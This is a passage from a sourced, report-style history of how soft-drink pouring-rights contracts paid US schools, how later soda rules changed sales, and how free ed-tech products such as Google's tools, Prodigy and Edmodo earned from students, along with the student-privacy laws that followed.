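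These sums made little difference to a district's budget. In Grand Rapids the guaranteed payment was 0.4 percent of the budget, and critics put the figure for Colorado Springs at half a percent. The Oregon districts spent about $7,000 per student, so their contracts supplied between 0.17 and 0.34 percent of that spending.

Most of the money came from students. Pinson calculated that students and other customers would have to spend about $10 million over 12 years to reach Hillsboro's guaranteed minimum. The district would receive $3 million of that and the bottler $7 million. The bottler itself contributed $1.3 million, mostly as a playing field.

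The bottler had to cover the cost of making the drinks, delivering them and maintaining the machines out of the $7 million, but Nestle found it hard to imagine that companies lost money. In New York, schools typically charged $1 a can, or $24 for a case of 24. The wholesale cost was about $5 a case, which left $19 for delivery, labor, overhead and the school's share. Schools often paid for the machines' electricity. Johanson and colleagues pointed out that schools usually kept about 45 cents of every dollar spent on gift wrap, compared with 33 cents for drinks.

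The bottler usually emptied the machines and calculated the commission it owed. Most contracts let the school request an audit, but Johanson and colleagues could not tell how often schools requested one.

Because the money came from students, a contract was worth less where students had little to spend. Fort Worth, Texas, hoped for as much as $5 million over ten years, but its best offer was $3.2 million from Coca-Cola, or about $4 a year for each of its 76,000 students. Eldon Ray, a district official, told Walsh that companies seemed to expect fewer sales in an urban district with more poverty. The school board turned the offer down and let individual schools keep making their own agreements. Nationally, the federal survey that Almeling cites found contracts in 35 percent of low-poverty districts but only 20.5 percent of high-poverty ones. By contrast, poor schools had been the most likely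 to sign up for Channel One. Its advertisers paid for an audience, so it did not need students to spend money at school.

### Why districts signed

Schools valued the money mainly because they could spend it as they liked. The principals the GAO interviewed used it for field trips, musical instruments and teacher training, and one California high school put $80,000 toward a running track. Most of a school's ordinary budget is committed to salaries and buildings, so half a percent of the total can be a much larger share of what a principal is free to spend.

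The Nation reported that the Colorado Springs school district was $12 million in debt when its superintendent, Kenneth Burnley, arrived in 1989. Until 1996, voters had not approved a tax increase for education in more than two decades. Burnley said that taxpayers had challenged the district to be more businesslike, and he realized that it could sell access to its students. The head of the local teachers' union said she had not received a single complaint about the Coca-Cola contract. But Ed Bailey, a fifth-grade teacher, said that many teachers quietly opposed the district's advertising and that some hid the posters they were supposed to display.

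Officials also argued that the contracts changed little, because schools already sold soda. A school board member told the GAO that his district had held exclusive soft-drink agreements since the 1950s, and that schools had simply learned to make money from them. Administrators made a similar argument to Sheehan before he voted against his district's contract. Nestle quotes an Ohio administrator who noted that Americans drank billions of gallons of soda a year and asked, "Why shouldn't schools get their share?" If a student would otherwise have bought the same can at a shop, selling it at school raises money without changing what the student drinks.

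Bottlers that paid districts in advance had reason to want volume targets, because a minimum volume shifted to the district some of the risk that students would buy less than expected. Portland's bottler agreed to pay $2.2 million in advance over eight years, $1.9 million of it at the start.

Some districts' and bottlers' own documents make it harder to accept that all the sales would have happened anyway. Eugene wrote in its request for proposals that it wanted to maximize volume and income. Contracts in Hillsboro and Tigard-Tualatin let the bottler run promotions on campus "designed to increase the sale" of its products, and Salem-Keizer assumed in its forecast that sales would grow by 5 percent every year. The parties hoped for higher sales, but these documents do not establish that students drank more.

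### Did volume pay make students drink more?

One Florida school district reported that sales had risen 75 percent by the end of the second year of its vending contract. Soft drinks and high-sugar fruit and sports drinks accounted for most of the increase. The district had no comparison group of similar schools without such a contract, so the increase is not strong evidence that the contract raised consumption.

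Sales under a new contract can rise because the company installs more machines or, if the district measures sales in dollars, because prices go up. An exclusive contract can also increase one company's sales by removing its competitor. Colorado Springs gave up its Pepsi machines when it signed with Coca-Cola, so Coca-Cola's sales there could have grown even if students bought no more soda. Some school sales may also replace drinks that students would have bought on the way home.

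Soft-drink consumption was also rising nationally. Nestle cites a national survey in which children aged 2 to 17 drank just under 7 ounces of sugar-sweetened soft drinks a day in 1989–91 and 9.5 ounces in 1994–95. At that pace, intake would grow by about 15 percent every two years. The national trend might therefore explain about a fifth of the Florida increase, though school sales may not have grown at the same rate as total consumption.

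That survey predates most school contracts, so something else must have caused much of the rise. A later analysis, *Beverage patterns and trends among school-aged children in the US, 1989-2008*, found that the calories children got from soft drinks and sports drinks kept increasing. Contracts spread during the same period, but many other influences on what children drank may have spread too. National averages cannot isolate the contracts' effect. Researchers would need to compare students at schools with contracts to similar students at schools without them.

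Briefel and colleagues found that children consumed fewer sugary drinks at schools without snack bars or pouring-rights contracts. *Beyond Food Promotion*, a systematic review of the food industry's influence on children's diets, found no other relevant study of pouring-rights contracts. The association may not be causal, because schools that turn down soda contracts may also have more health-conscious parents or stricter rules about food. The result also does not distinguish contracts that paid commission from those that paid a flat fee.

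A direct test of whether paying districts by volume raises sales would compare similar districts with the same number of machines and the same selling hours, some paid by commission and others paid a fixed amount. Neither of the large contract reviews could make this comparison. Johanson and colleagues assumed that every school sold the national average for its grade level, so their method could not have detected any effect of commissions on sales.

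### Availability, commission and exclusivity

The Pueblo high school that tripled its sales offers some evidence that students buy more when machines are closer. A school could add machines without a commission or an exclusive contract, but a commission gives it a reason to do so. Many schools could also have sold drinks for more of the day. Nestle cites a survey of 55 Minnesota high schools, published in 1996, which found that 95 percent of those with vending machines left them unlocked during some school hours, but only 29 percent left them unlocked all day. If commissions raise consumption, it is probably mainly because schools respond by making drinks easier to buy. A study that held the number of machines and the selling hours constant would then miss most of the effect.

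The Grand Rapids contract guaranteed the district at least $20 per student in commission, plus $10 for exclusivity. The $10 was fixed, and the commission rose with sales only once they were high enough to earn more than the minimum. A district that expected to stay below that level had no financial reason to sell more drinks. But the GAO reported that Grand Rapids' total could rise from $785,000 to an estimated $1.5 million, so the district had much to gain from higher sales.

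Exclusivity had its own effects, mostly on which brands students saw. Denver's schools made Pepsi their official sponsor and only soft-drink brand in return for more than $5.4 million. When Channel One later sought a contract with the district, Pepsi objected because the program carried Coca-Cola commercials. According to Westword's *Off Limits*, the objection influenced the district's decision. Denver students may have seen fewer commercials in class as a result, though Pepsi objected to protect its own advertising. In Oregon, three districts agreed to take legal action if a rival company tried to associate its products with their schools.

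People sometimes blamed exclusivity for things that other payments had caused. In 1998, a Georgia high school suspended a student for wearing a Pepsi shirt on a day devoted to Coca-Cola. Walsh reported that the school was trying to win a $10,000 contest by impressing Coca-Cola officials, though Nestle presents the suspension as an absurd result of exclusive contracts.

In March 2001, Education Week (2001) reported, Coca-Cola said it would encourage its bottlers to seek nonexclusive agreements that still gave schools a percentage of sales. Jeffrey Dunn, who ran the company's North American business, said the pursuit of the best deal had "diverted educators from their primary mission." Under the proposed agreements, other brands could compete for students' money, but a school would still earn more when students bought more of Coca-Cola's drinks.

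Coca-Cola could not impose the change, because its bottlers were independent companies. Of the 120 contracts that Johanson and colleagues reviewed five years later, 111 were exclusive and only one was explicitly non-exclusive. Some of the exclusive contracts probably dated from before the announcement, since contracts could run for ten years or more.

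## 2003–2024: new rules for school soft drinks and what they changed

From 2003 onward, states, school districts, drinks companies and eventually the federal government restricted soft drinks in schools. Most of the new rules limited which drinks a school could sell, and few addressed the commissions and volume targets that rewarded schools for selling more.

Until then, according to GAO's *School Meal Programs* (2005), federal law only barred schools from selling "foods of minimal nutritional value," which included soda, in cafeterias at mealtimes. Vending machines elsewhere in the school could sell soda all day. Nearly nine in ten schools sold food or drinks outside the federal meal programs in 2003–04, and the top-earning 30 percent of high schools each raised more than $125,000 that year from these sales. Rethinking Schools, citing the same GAO report, says nearly three-quarters of high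 schools had an exclusive drinks contract.

GAO also found that usually nobody was in charge of all the sales in a school. Food-service directors ran the cafeteria counters, principals approved the vending machines, and clubs and parents' groups held their own sales. A rule about vending machines therefore might not affect the school's other sellers.

### Districts and states

Seattle's school district went furthest in 2004, when it ended its exclusive agreement with Coca-Cola, prohibited future exclusive drinks contracts and set nutrition standards for whatever its schools sold. It did so despite a tight budget, after public campaigns about nutrition and commercialism. Ending the contract also ended the payments that came with it, so the district's financial incentives changed along with the products its schools sold.

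GAO visited six other districts that had replaced some soda, candy and fried food with healthier items, and officials there often feared losing revenue. None had reliable figures on what the change had cost, but the limited data suggested that changes in revenue varied by district. GAO had picked the six from about 100 districts and schools already known for such efforts, so their experience may not apply to districts that depended more heavily on soda.

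California passed a law in 2003 that banned soda from elementary and middle schools and limited its sale in high schools during school hours, according to *The Association between the Availability of Sugar-Sweetened Beverage in School Vending Machines*. High schools could still earn commissions on soda sales, but they had less time to do so and could not allow the all-day sales that John Bushey had encouraged in Colorado Springs. Grummon, Oliva and colleagues (2015) point out in *Association Between Student Purchases of Beverages During the School Commute* that students could still buy soda elsewhere, including from stores on the way to school.

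Most of the early rules covered soda and little else. By the 2007–08 school year, half of middle school students and 28 percent of high school students were in districts that banned the sale of regular soda. Only 13 percent of middle school students and 2 percent of high school students were in districts that also banned other sugary drinks, such as sports drinks and fruit drinks with added sugar. *Factors Affecting Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Availability in Competitive Venues of US Secondary Schools* (Terry-McElrath, O'Malley and Johnston, 2012) cites these figures from a review of district policies.

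### The 2006 agreement

In August 2005, the drinks industry announced its own limits on soft drinks in schools. Under the American Beverage Association's policy (*Beverage Industry Announces New School Vending Policy*, 2005), elementary schools would get only water and juice, and middle schools would get no full-calorie soft drinks until after school. High schools could still fill half of their vending selections with soft drinks. Existing contracts did not have to change until they expired, unless both sides agreed to act sooner.

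In May 2006 Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and Cadbury Schweppes agreed to stricter limits with the Alliance for a Healthier Generation, a joint project of the American Heart Association and former President Bill Clinton's foundation. Under the terms given in the Clinton Foundation's *Alliance for a Healthier Generation and Industry Leaders Set Healthy School Beverage Guidelines*, elementary and middle schools would sell only water, low-fat or fat-free milk, and juice without added sweetener. High schools could also sell diet soda, other low-calorie drinks, and sports drinks with up to 100 calories per 12-ounce container. The limits covered the school day and clubs and child care before and after school.

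The companies had legal reasons to agree. Beverage Industry, a trade magazine, reported that the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, dropped a planned lawsuit against them after the announcement.

The published terms covered products and portion sizes but did not mention commissions, volume targets or exclusivity. In a list of questions and answers, the Clinton Foundation's *School Beverage Policy Announcement* said that the companies and their bottlers would amend existing contracts "in the spirit of mutual financial fairness." This left each district to negotiate who would bear the cost of lower sales.

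Robert Wescott, an economist whose firm monitored the agreement, told the Los Angeles Times in 2012 that under the new contracts, upfront contributions, scoreboards and sports equipment had "pretty much disappeared. Except the revenue sharing, that remains." The story was reprinted as Prepared Foods' *Drinks in Schools*. If he was right, schools lost most of the fixed part of the payment and kept the part that rose with sales, which critics of volume pay may not have wanted. Schools may also have found it easier to leave a contract early, since a school that had received no advance would have none to repay.

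Terry-McElrath and colleagues' national survey also suggests that schools were still being paid based on drink sales. From 2007 to 2009, 65 percent of middle school students and 75 percent of high school students attended schools with an exclusive drinks contract. About nine in ten of those students attended schools that received a percentage of sales, a bonus once sales passed a set amount, or both.

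### How long existing contracts delayed the change

The agreement called for 75 percent of schools under contract to comply before the 2008–09 school year and all of them a year later. The companies could not meet these deadlines alone. Education Week reported that district officials also had to act, and that the national companies could only encourage their local bottlers to renegotiate.

Susan Neely, the head of the American Beverage Association, told a Senate committee that nearly 80 percent of schools under contract complied fully after two years. By the start of the 2009–10 school year, 98.8 percent of the schools and districts measured complied fully, according to the Clinton Foundation's *Beverage Industry Delivers on Commitment to Remove Regular Soft Drinks in Schools*. The association said the greatest progress came in the summer of 2009, just before the final deadline.

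Waiting for the contracts to expire would probably have taken much longer. The Oregon contracts described earlier lasted nine years on average. If districts had signed contracts of that length at a steady rate, only a third would have expired between 2006 and 2009. Hillsboro's 12-year contract, signed in 1998, could have kept soda in its schools until 2010 under the industry's 2005 policy. Unless many schools already met the new limits, most must have changed what they sold before their contracts expired.

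This was easier because the companies that held the contracts had publicly committed to the change. Portland had acted alone when it removed sports drinks from its middle schools, and it had to pay Coca-Cola a penalty.

### How far soda sales fell

The main evaluation of the agreement is *Industry self-regulation to improve student health* (Wescott, Fitzpatrick and Phillips, 2012). They used the bottlers' own records of shipments to schools, collected in 2005 and twice a year from 2007 through 2010, and compared them with separate data drawn from contracts. Between 2004 and the 2009–10 school year, the calories in these shipments fell by 90 percent and the volume of full-calorie soft drinks fell by 97 percent. The average high school student bought 12.5 ounces of full-calorie soda a week at school in 2004 and 0.4 ounces a week in 2009–10.

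Wescott's firm had also prepared the American Beverage Association's progress reports and depended on the bottlers for its data, although the authors called the monitoring independent. An error large enough to hide a failure seems unlikely, because surveys of schools also found soda becoming less common. But the association acknowledged that the records covered only the bottlers' shipments and missed drinks that schools bought from other suppliers. In 2010–11, a year after the final deadline, 25 percent of high school students could still buy sugary soda at school, down from 54 percent in 2006–07. That figure and the shipment data could both be accurate, because a school with one little-used soda machine counts as selling soda but adds almost nothing to shipments.

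The agreement accounts for only part of the decline. CNN's *School Soft Drink Sales Slump* (2005) reported an industry study finding that school sales of non-diet soft drinks fell by more than 24 percent between 2002 and 2004. At that pace, they would have roughly halved by 2009–10 without any agreement. State and district bans account for some of the rest. But sales fell much faster than they would have at the earlier rate, and they fell nationwide, including in places with no ban.

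### Students who drank something else

Sales of sports drinks in schools rose by nearly 70 percent in the same two years that soda sales fell, so students or schools were already switching before the agreement. Terry-McElrath and colleagues found the same pattern afterward. Among middle school students whose schools sold any drinks outside the meal programs, the share who could buy soda fell from 28 percent in 2007 to 15 percent in 2009. In high schools it fell from 54 to 34 percent. But the share of high school students who could buy some kind of sugary drink fell only from 95 to 94 percent. In middle schools it fell from 81 to 74 percent, which was not statistically significant.

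The survey counted a small sports drink the same as a large soda, so it could not detect most of what the 2006 agreement required. A school that replaced 20-ounce sodas with 12-ounce sports drinks would have cut the sugar in each purchase by more than half, but the survey would have shown no improvement in students' access to sugary drinks. This helps explain how calories could fall by 90 percent while access stayed nearly the same. Unlike a ban on soda alone, the agreement's calorie cap also applied to whatever replaced soda.

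Taber, Chriqui and colleagues (2015) examined what students drank in states that banned soda in schools, in *The association between state bans on soda only and adolescent substitution*. They used a 2010 government survey of 8,696 high school students in 27 states and divided the students into four groups by whether their state had a soda ban and whether their school had a machine selling sugary drinks of any kind. None of the states banned other sugary drinks in high schools, and 69 percent of students in the states with soda bans still attended a school with such a machine.

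Students with a vending machine at school in a state that banned soda drank 1.25 times as many servings of sports drinks and 1.29 times as many energy drinks as students with a machine in a state that allowed it. The comparison adjusted for race, sex, grade, region, state income and the food available at home. The researchers thought students might be replacing soda with these drinks, but warned that the survey could not establish this. States may have passed bans because their students already drank a lot of sugary drinks.

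The study's unadjusted averages give another reason for doubt. Students with a machine drank 5.4 servings of soda a week where the state banned it in schools and 5.2 where it did not. If students were replacing soda with sports drinks, the first figure should be lower. The students who drank more sports drinks may have added them to their usual soda. Students without a machine in states that allowed soda also drank more sports and energy drinks than the comparison group, perhaps because they left campus to buy them.

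In 2012, Taber and three colleagues published a study of younger students that followed children in 40 states from fifth grade in 2004 to eighth grade in 2007. In states that banned only soda, two-thirds of the eighth graders could buy sugary drinks at school, the same share as in states with no rule. In states that banned all sugary drinks, access was about 15 percentage points lower, and the share of students who bought them at school was about 7 points lower. But under every kind of policy, about 85 percent of students had consumed a sugary drink in the past week.

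The John Locke Foundation, a think tank, reported in *Soda bans don't reduce consumption of sugary drinks* (2012) that the National Institutes of Health and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, funded that earlier study. The think tank concluded that students in schools with full bans brought drinks from home. But the result would look the same if they had kept drinking what they always drank at home. A student who cut down from ten drinks a week to three would also still count among the 85 percent.

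### Why total consumption hardly changed

Schools supplied a small part of the sugary drinks teenagers consumed. In 2004, the average high school student bought 12.5 ounces of soda a week at school, which contained about 150 calories. Americans aged 14 to 18 got nearly 1,600 calories a week from soda in 2005–06, so school sales accounted for less than a tenth of that. For all sugary drinks, Terry-McElrath and colleagues cite a similar estimate of 7 to 15 percent of the weekday total. Removing every sugary drink from schools would therefore lower total consumption by too little for many studies to detect, even if students did not replace those drinks with others.

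A trial in Maine fits this explanation. Four schools reduced or removed sugary drinks for a year, while three others did not. Researchers followed 456 students and found little effect on their overall consumption of these drinks, according to Medical Xpress' *Eliminating soda from school diets does not affect overall consumption* (2008). Johnson, Bruemmer and colleagues (2009) looked at drinking at school, where an effect should be easier to see. Among 9,151 students at 64 middle schools, those with more sugary drinks on sale around them drank more of them.

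The systematic review *Effectiveness of school food environment policies on children's dietary behaviors* found that children's usual intake fell by 0.18 servings a day, or a little over one serving a week, in three interventions. In four other studies, intake at school did not change significantly. This is puzzling because a rule about school sales should affect drinking at school first. Some of the interventions combined food rules with other measures, which may have influenced what children drank at home.

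### Federal rules of 2014 and 2016

In 2010, Congress passed a law that let the Department of Agriculture set standards for all food and drinks sold in schools, including those sold outside the meal programs. The department's Smart Snacks standards took effect in 2014. According to *Are Nutrition Standards for Beverages in Schools Associated with Healthier Beverage Intakes*, they allow elementary and middle schools to sell water, milk and pure juice, and high schools to also sell diet drinks and other drinks with up to 60 calories. A sports drink at the 100-calorie limit in the industry's 2006 agreement would break the federal standard. The federal standards apply to any drink a school sells, so they also covered the outside suppliers that the agreement had missed.

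On average, 85 percent of the drinks on sale in middle schools and 74 percent in high schools met the standards. High school students were less likely to consume prohibited drinks if more of their school's drinks complied, although this result was of borderline statistical significance. There was no such relationship in middle schools.

In 2016 the department also prohibited schools from marketing food and drinks that fail the standards, so a bottler could no longer advertise full-sugar soda on the front of a machine that was not allowed to sell it. But the rule covered only the school day. ChangeLab Solutions' *Restricting Food and Beverage Marketing in Schools* (2017) suggested that districts extend it to sports events and other after-school activities, and also limit brand marketing. Without limits on brand marketing, a company that values loyalty more than sales could still put its name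 in front of students by selling them water or diet soda.

### Universities as a comparison

None of these rules applied to universities, so their contracts give some idea of what drinks companies seek when a customer can sell any product. *Incentives and penalties tied to sales volume in contracts between beverage companies* (2022) examined 131 contracts that Coca-Cola and Pepsi had with 124 large public universities in 2018 and 2019. In 95 percent of the contracts, at least one payment or penalty depended on sales volume, and 79 percent paid commission. In 39 percent, a university that sold too little faced a consequence, usually a lower payment.

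About one university contract in seven paid more for selling carbonated soft drinks than for selling bottled water. Where researchers could compare commission rates, 82 of 96 contracts paid the same percentage on a 20-ounce bottle of either, and the averages were 44 percent for soft drinks and 42 percent for water. The usual contract therefore rewarded selling more drinks of any kind and left the university to decide which to promote. The study discloses grants for work on university contracts by the Center for Science in the Public Interest, the group that had planned to sue the drinks companies.

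The University of California, Berkeley, renewed its contract with PepsiCo in 2023 for ten years. The sponsorship fee started at $570,000 a year. It falls by 1 percent for each percent by which sales fall short of 59,863 units, according to *Pouring Rights Contracts Between Soda Companies and Public Universities*. A 10 percent shortfall in the first year would have cost the university $57,000. If sales exceed the threshold, the university receives a rebate calculated in the same way.

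Some dining managers at California's public universities described pressure to hit sales targets under these terms. One manager recalled telling a dining service that had tired of Pepsi that the service was "an integral part of our volume" and had to promote the drinks.

School contracts in 2007–2009 were almost as likely to tie payments to sales as university contracts were a decade later. Schools and universities differed much more in what they could sell. The comparison is limited because university students are adults, many live on campus, and college sports give sponsors a large television audience. Even so, it suggests that the school rules changed which drinks were sold but not how payments were usually calculated.

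Some universities voluntarily changed which drinks they sold or promoted. The University of California, San Francisco, stopped selling sugary drinks in 2015, and a study of 214 employees found that their average intake of these drinks had fallen by 49 percent up to a year later. This was a far larger drop than in any of the school studies, perhaps because employees bought more of their drinks at work than students bought at school. In 2018 the University of British Columbia amended its Coca-Cola contract to end the promotion of sugary drinks.

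### The part of the incentive that few rules touched

| Rule | Product and access | Marketing | Payment to the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| California law, 2003 | No soda in elementary and middle schools; limited hours in high schools | Unchanged | Formula unchanged |
| Seattle policy, 2004 | Nutrition standards | Advertising policy | Exclusive contract ended, new ones prohibited |
| Industry agreement, 2006 | No full-calorie soda; limits on calories and portions | Unchanged | Left to each district and bottler |
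| Federal standards, 2014 | Stricter calorie limits, whoever the supplier | Unchanged | Formula unchanged |
| Federal marketing rule, 2016 | Unchanged | No marketing of prohibited drinks during the school day | Formula unchanged |

Once the rules had changed which drinks schools sold, it mattered less that the commission formula stayed the same. A school that earned commission on water and diet soda still had a reason to sell more, but students didn't consume more sugar as a result. Where a rule covered only soda, schools still had an incentive to sell sugary sports drinks.

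Terry-McElrath and colleagues' survey offers some evidence on whether the payment formula affects what a school sells. They compared middle schools that all had exclusive drinks contracts but were paid in different ways. Soda was available to 13 percent of students in schools that received neither a percentage of sales nor a bonus for high sales, 21 percent in schools that received one of the two, and 34 percent in schools that received both. For sugary drinks of any kind, the figures were 64, 74 and 85 percent. The survey found no significant relationship in high schools.

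The middle school result fits the idea that sales-based pay encouraged schools to keep selling soda. It could also mean that districts that needed money more both negotiated for sales bonuses and resisted removing soda. The survey measured what students could buy, not what they drank. Only about one in eight middle school students covered by a contract attended a school without sales-based pay. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation also funded this research.

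The supplier's influence over the choice of drinks also seemed to matter. In middle schools where the supplier had a major say in what the vending machines sold, 43 percent of students could buy soda, compared with 17 percent in other middle schools. In high schools the figures were 68 and 37 percent. Terry-McElrath and colleagues suggested that schools sign contracts that give the supplier no say in what is sold, and that they depend less on the payments.

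A few lawmakers have tried to regulate the payments themselves. In 2015, Quebec banned tobacco companies from offering rebates or other benefits to retailers. In February 2021, New York legislators introduced a bill to stop public agencies from signing contracts that set a minimum volume for sugary drinks. A ban on minimums would protect an agency from penalties for selling too little, but on its own it would still let the agency earn a commission for selling more.

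## 2006–2025: free school software and what companies got in return

Google began giving schools free email and office software in 2006, and other companies later gave them free games, videos and messaging services. Schools usually got no money in return, and they did not have to agree to exclude competitors. Nobody paid at the school, so the company's gain was harder to see than with a vending machine. Google's internal documents describe students as future customers. The company behind Prodigy, a mathematics game, sold upgrades to parents, and Edmodo, a classroom messaging service, showed advertisements to students.

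### Google and future customers

The best evidence of Google's thinking comes from internal documents in a lawsuit. Hundreds of American school districts have sued Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap for what they spent dealing with social media's harm to students' mental health. NBC News reported on the documents in January 2026. According to The Verge's *Chromebooks train schoolkids to be loyal customers, internal Google document suggests*, Google staff wrote in one of them, a November 2020 presentation, that getting children into the company's ecosystem of connected products "leads to brand trust and loyalty over their lifetime."

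In Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), the districts' lawyers quote what appears to be the same presentation. In the presentation, Google staff also argued that investing in schools "helps onboard kids into Google's ecosystem" and that the brand of laptop students use at school influences what they buy later. Another document mentioned the opportunity to create a pipeline of future users and creators. Google replied that the documents misrepresent its work.

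Schools bought Chromebooks, Google's low-cost laptops, and students used Google's free applications on them or on other companies' machines. Free school software can make switching to another company's product harder for students as well as schools. A student who has kept every essay in one company's software since third grade may find it inconvenient to switch as an adult. Soft-drink companies seem to have hoped for lasting loyalty too. Hoping for loyalty gives a company reason to reach children early and make a product they like, but not to seek every extra minute of use.

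An internal presentation is weak evidence that Chromebooks did make students buy more from Google as adults. Tech Oversight's *YouTube* (2026), a campaign group's digest of the court exhibits, highlights a comment from January 2021 about a product that "keeps a kid/teen for life." The group considers this the real goal of Google's school partnerships. However, the commenter wrote that the argument was "not just schools" but also a "cool" product, so they may have doubted that using Google at school was enough to keep anyone.

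YouTube, which Google owns, could also gain from students immediately, because more viewing lets it show more ads. In June 2012, its education team estimated that over 70 percent of American schools blocked the site, preventing 42 billion views a year. The team multiplied 8,300 blocked views a day by 14,000 school districts and, apparently, by 365 days. Using a 180-day school year would give about 21 billion. The team's ideal solution was a new web domain, which Tech Oversight calls a scheme to get around schools' filters. However, a separate address for educational videos might also have let schools keep blocking the rest of YouTube.

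In 2015, YouTube staff saw another opportunity in the difference in viewing between a typical Thursday and a typical Saturday, which they estimated at 80 million hours. The company's representative testified that it had no data showing that students who used YouTube got better grades. In an example from one internal presentation, YouTube recommended a funny acceptance speech by the actor Will Ferrell to someone watching a video about linear equations. Staff recognized that such recommendations made it hard to stay on track. They also noted that if YouTube stopped recommending other videos alongside lessons, the other videos would "have far less reach."

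In 2023, Google fully released Player for Education, which lets teachers assign a video without advertisements, recommendations or links back to YouTube. An earlier version of YouTube for schools, from 2011, restricted what students could watch, but only 4 percent of districts had adopted it by 2012. Lieff Cabraser attributes the low adoption to technical faults and a lack of resources.

The brief presents one side's case, and its quotations come from many employees over more than a decade. No jury weighed those quotations in the first case chosen for trial, from Breathitt County, Kentucky, because Google and the other companies settled it in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The settlement totaled $27 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*. It covered only that district, and about 1,200 similar cases remained.

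### Prodigy and upgrades for families

Prodigy is a fantasy game in which students in grades one to eight cast spells by answering math questions. By 2021, about 90,000 American schools were using it for free. That February, 22 groups asked the FTC to investigate the company behind it. Their complaint, Campaign for Commercial-Free Childhood's *Request for Investigation of Deceptive and Unfair Practices* (2021), explains how the free game led to sales.

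Prodigy Education sold memberships for $59.88 a year, or $107.40 if parents paid monthly. The school version did not advertise memberships, but it locked parts of the game and displayed messages telling students to play at home. Some messages also told them to ask a parent how to unlock the feature, and one invited them to come back after 4 p.m. to spin a prize wheel. At home, students without a membership saw frequent promotions for it. The campaigners counted 16 different membership advertisements and four math problems in 19 minutes, though a single short test may not be typical.

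Teachers who looked only at the school version would have missed these promotions. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2021) warned the FTC that teachers might unknowingly assign a game that put commercial pressure on children. Even in class, students could tell who had paid, because members' characters wore special clothes and rode on clouds. Members also gained levels faster than classmates who answered the same number of questions correctly. Schools thus gave Prodigy a large audience and put members and non-members in the same room, where the difference would matter most to a child.

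James Bigg, a company spokesman, disputed the complaint in an interview for *Popular Interactive Math Game Prodigy Is Target of Complaint* (Klein, 2021). He said that the game mentioned memberships only "from time to time" and did not pressure anyone to upgrade. He also said that it showed no outside advertising and that the company did not sell or lease users' information. According to Bigg, all the educational content was free, and without subscriptions the company would have to charge everyone.

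Bigg also said that 95 percent of players used the free version. If the other 5 percent paid the prices in the complaint, memberships brought in about $3 to $5.40 per player per year, close to what Channel One had earned per student from advertising. A company that earns so little per player needs many players, which is a good reason to give the game to schools.

Prodigy Education argued that engagement helped learning, since students who played longer answered more questions. A Johns Hopkins University study of two schools, funded by the company, offers limited support. Researchers found a statistically significant but small relationship between playing Prodigy and state test scores. According to the complaint, a student would have to answer 888 questions to gain one point, which would probably take 30 to 40 hours. At the pace the campaigners recorded at home, it would take about 70 hours.

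The researchers found this relationship only for play at school. Play at home, where Prodigy promoted its memberships, had no significant relationship with test scores. Multitask theory predicts this kind of gap. But the study covered only two schools, and students who played a lot at home may have differed from those who did not, so it cannot settle the question. Bigg called the study overwhelmingly supportive. He added that the company had since introduced hints, video lessons and a chance for students to correct their mistakes.

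The FTC would not tell Klein whether it was investigating. One school district blocked the game in late March 2021, according to Shine (2021), a parent who had first alerted the campaigners to the game. The complaint does not seem to have deterred the company from selling upgrades. That September it introduced a more expensive membership costing over $180 a year, according to Fairplay, as the campaign was later called.

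### Edmodo and advertising

Edmodo let teachers set up virtual classrooms to hold discussions, share materials and give quizzes. School districts could pay for a subscription, but any teacher could use the free version. According to the FTC, the company estimated that about 600,000 American children under 13 used Edmodo in 2020, some of them kindergarteners. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that Edmodo's users worldwide increased by 1,500 percent in the first five months of the pandemic.

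Both the free and subscription versions of Edmodo collected information about students, including their location and device identifiers. On the free version, Edmodo used the identifiers to show advertisements, so it presumably earned more when students spent longer there. Its income from district subscriptions did not depend on advertising.

MediaPost's *Ed Tech Company Violated Children's Privacy Laws, FTC Says* quotes the government's complaint as calling Edmodo's advertising contextual, which normally means that a company matches an advertisement to the page a person is viewing rather than to a profile of that person. The FTC still objected because, under the federal children's privacy rule, a school can consent to data collection on parents' behalf only if the company uses the data for education. The agency treated even contextual advertising as a commercial use, for which Edmodo needed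 consent from parents themselves.

Edmodo's terms of service made schools and teachers "solely responsible" for getting parents' consent to collect children's data. Teachers could sign up without opening the terms, and those who opened them had to find this paragraph at the bottom of the second page. The FTC alleged that this was an unfair practice, the first time it had alleged one in a company's dealings with schools.

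Human Rights Watch examined Edmodo's software in 2022 and found that the company could tag children's devices for advertising and had embedded code that let other advertisers do the same. Edmodo denied sharing students' personal data with business partners or anyone else.

In May 2023, the FTC obtained an order that barred Edmodo from using children's data for advertising or to build profiles of them. The order also limited how long the company could keep the data and made it delete any models or algorithms it had developed from data collected without proper consent. This made little practical difference to American students, because Edmodo had closed its US service around September 2022. The FTC also suspended a $6 million penalty, about $10 for each child under 13 who used Edmodo in 2020. The company could not pay it, so the free service had evidently not made much money.

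THE Journal's *FTC Suit Against Edmodo is a Warning Shot for Ed Tech* (2023) included advice that schools should find out how companies like Edmodo "are actually making money" before signing up.

### What the privacy rules forbid

Concern about student data began well before the Edmodo case. In 2015, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained to the FTC about a Chromebook feature that copied students' browsing data to Google's servers. The group said the feature was on by default on Chromebooks sold to schools (Fortune, 2015).

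The California Legislature passed the *Student Online Personal Information Protection Act* (SOPIPA) in 2014, and it took effect in January 2016. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the law forbids companies from knowingly targeting advertising at students, selling their information, or profiling them for anything other than school purposes. It also restricts when companies may disclose the information. Companies must comply whether or not a school asks them to.

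But SOPIPA applies only to companies that know schools are the main users of their product and that designed and marketed it for schools, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Targeted Advertising and SOPIPA* (2016) explains. General-audience websites and applications are exempt, even if students can open them with a school login.

Districts can also impose limits by contract. In 2020, the Student Data Privacy Consortium, whose members include school districts and software companies, published a standard contract called the National Data Privacy Agreement. A company that signs it with one district can offer the same terms to others, so each district doesn't have to negotiate its own. The agreement forbids the company from selling student data or using it for targeted advertising. It also requires the company to delete the data or help transfer it when the district asks.

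The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) protects only children under 13. The FTC amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Parents must now opt in before a company can use their children's data for third-party targeted advertising, according to K-12 Dive, and companies cannot keep the data indefinitely.

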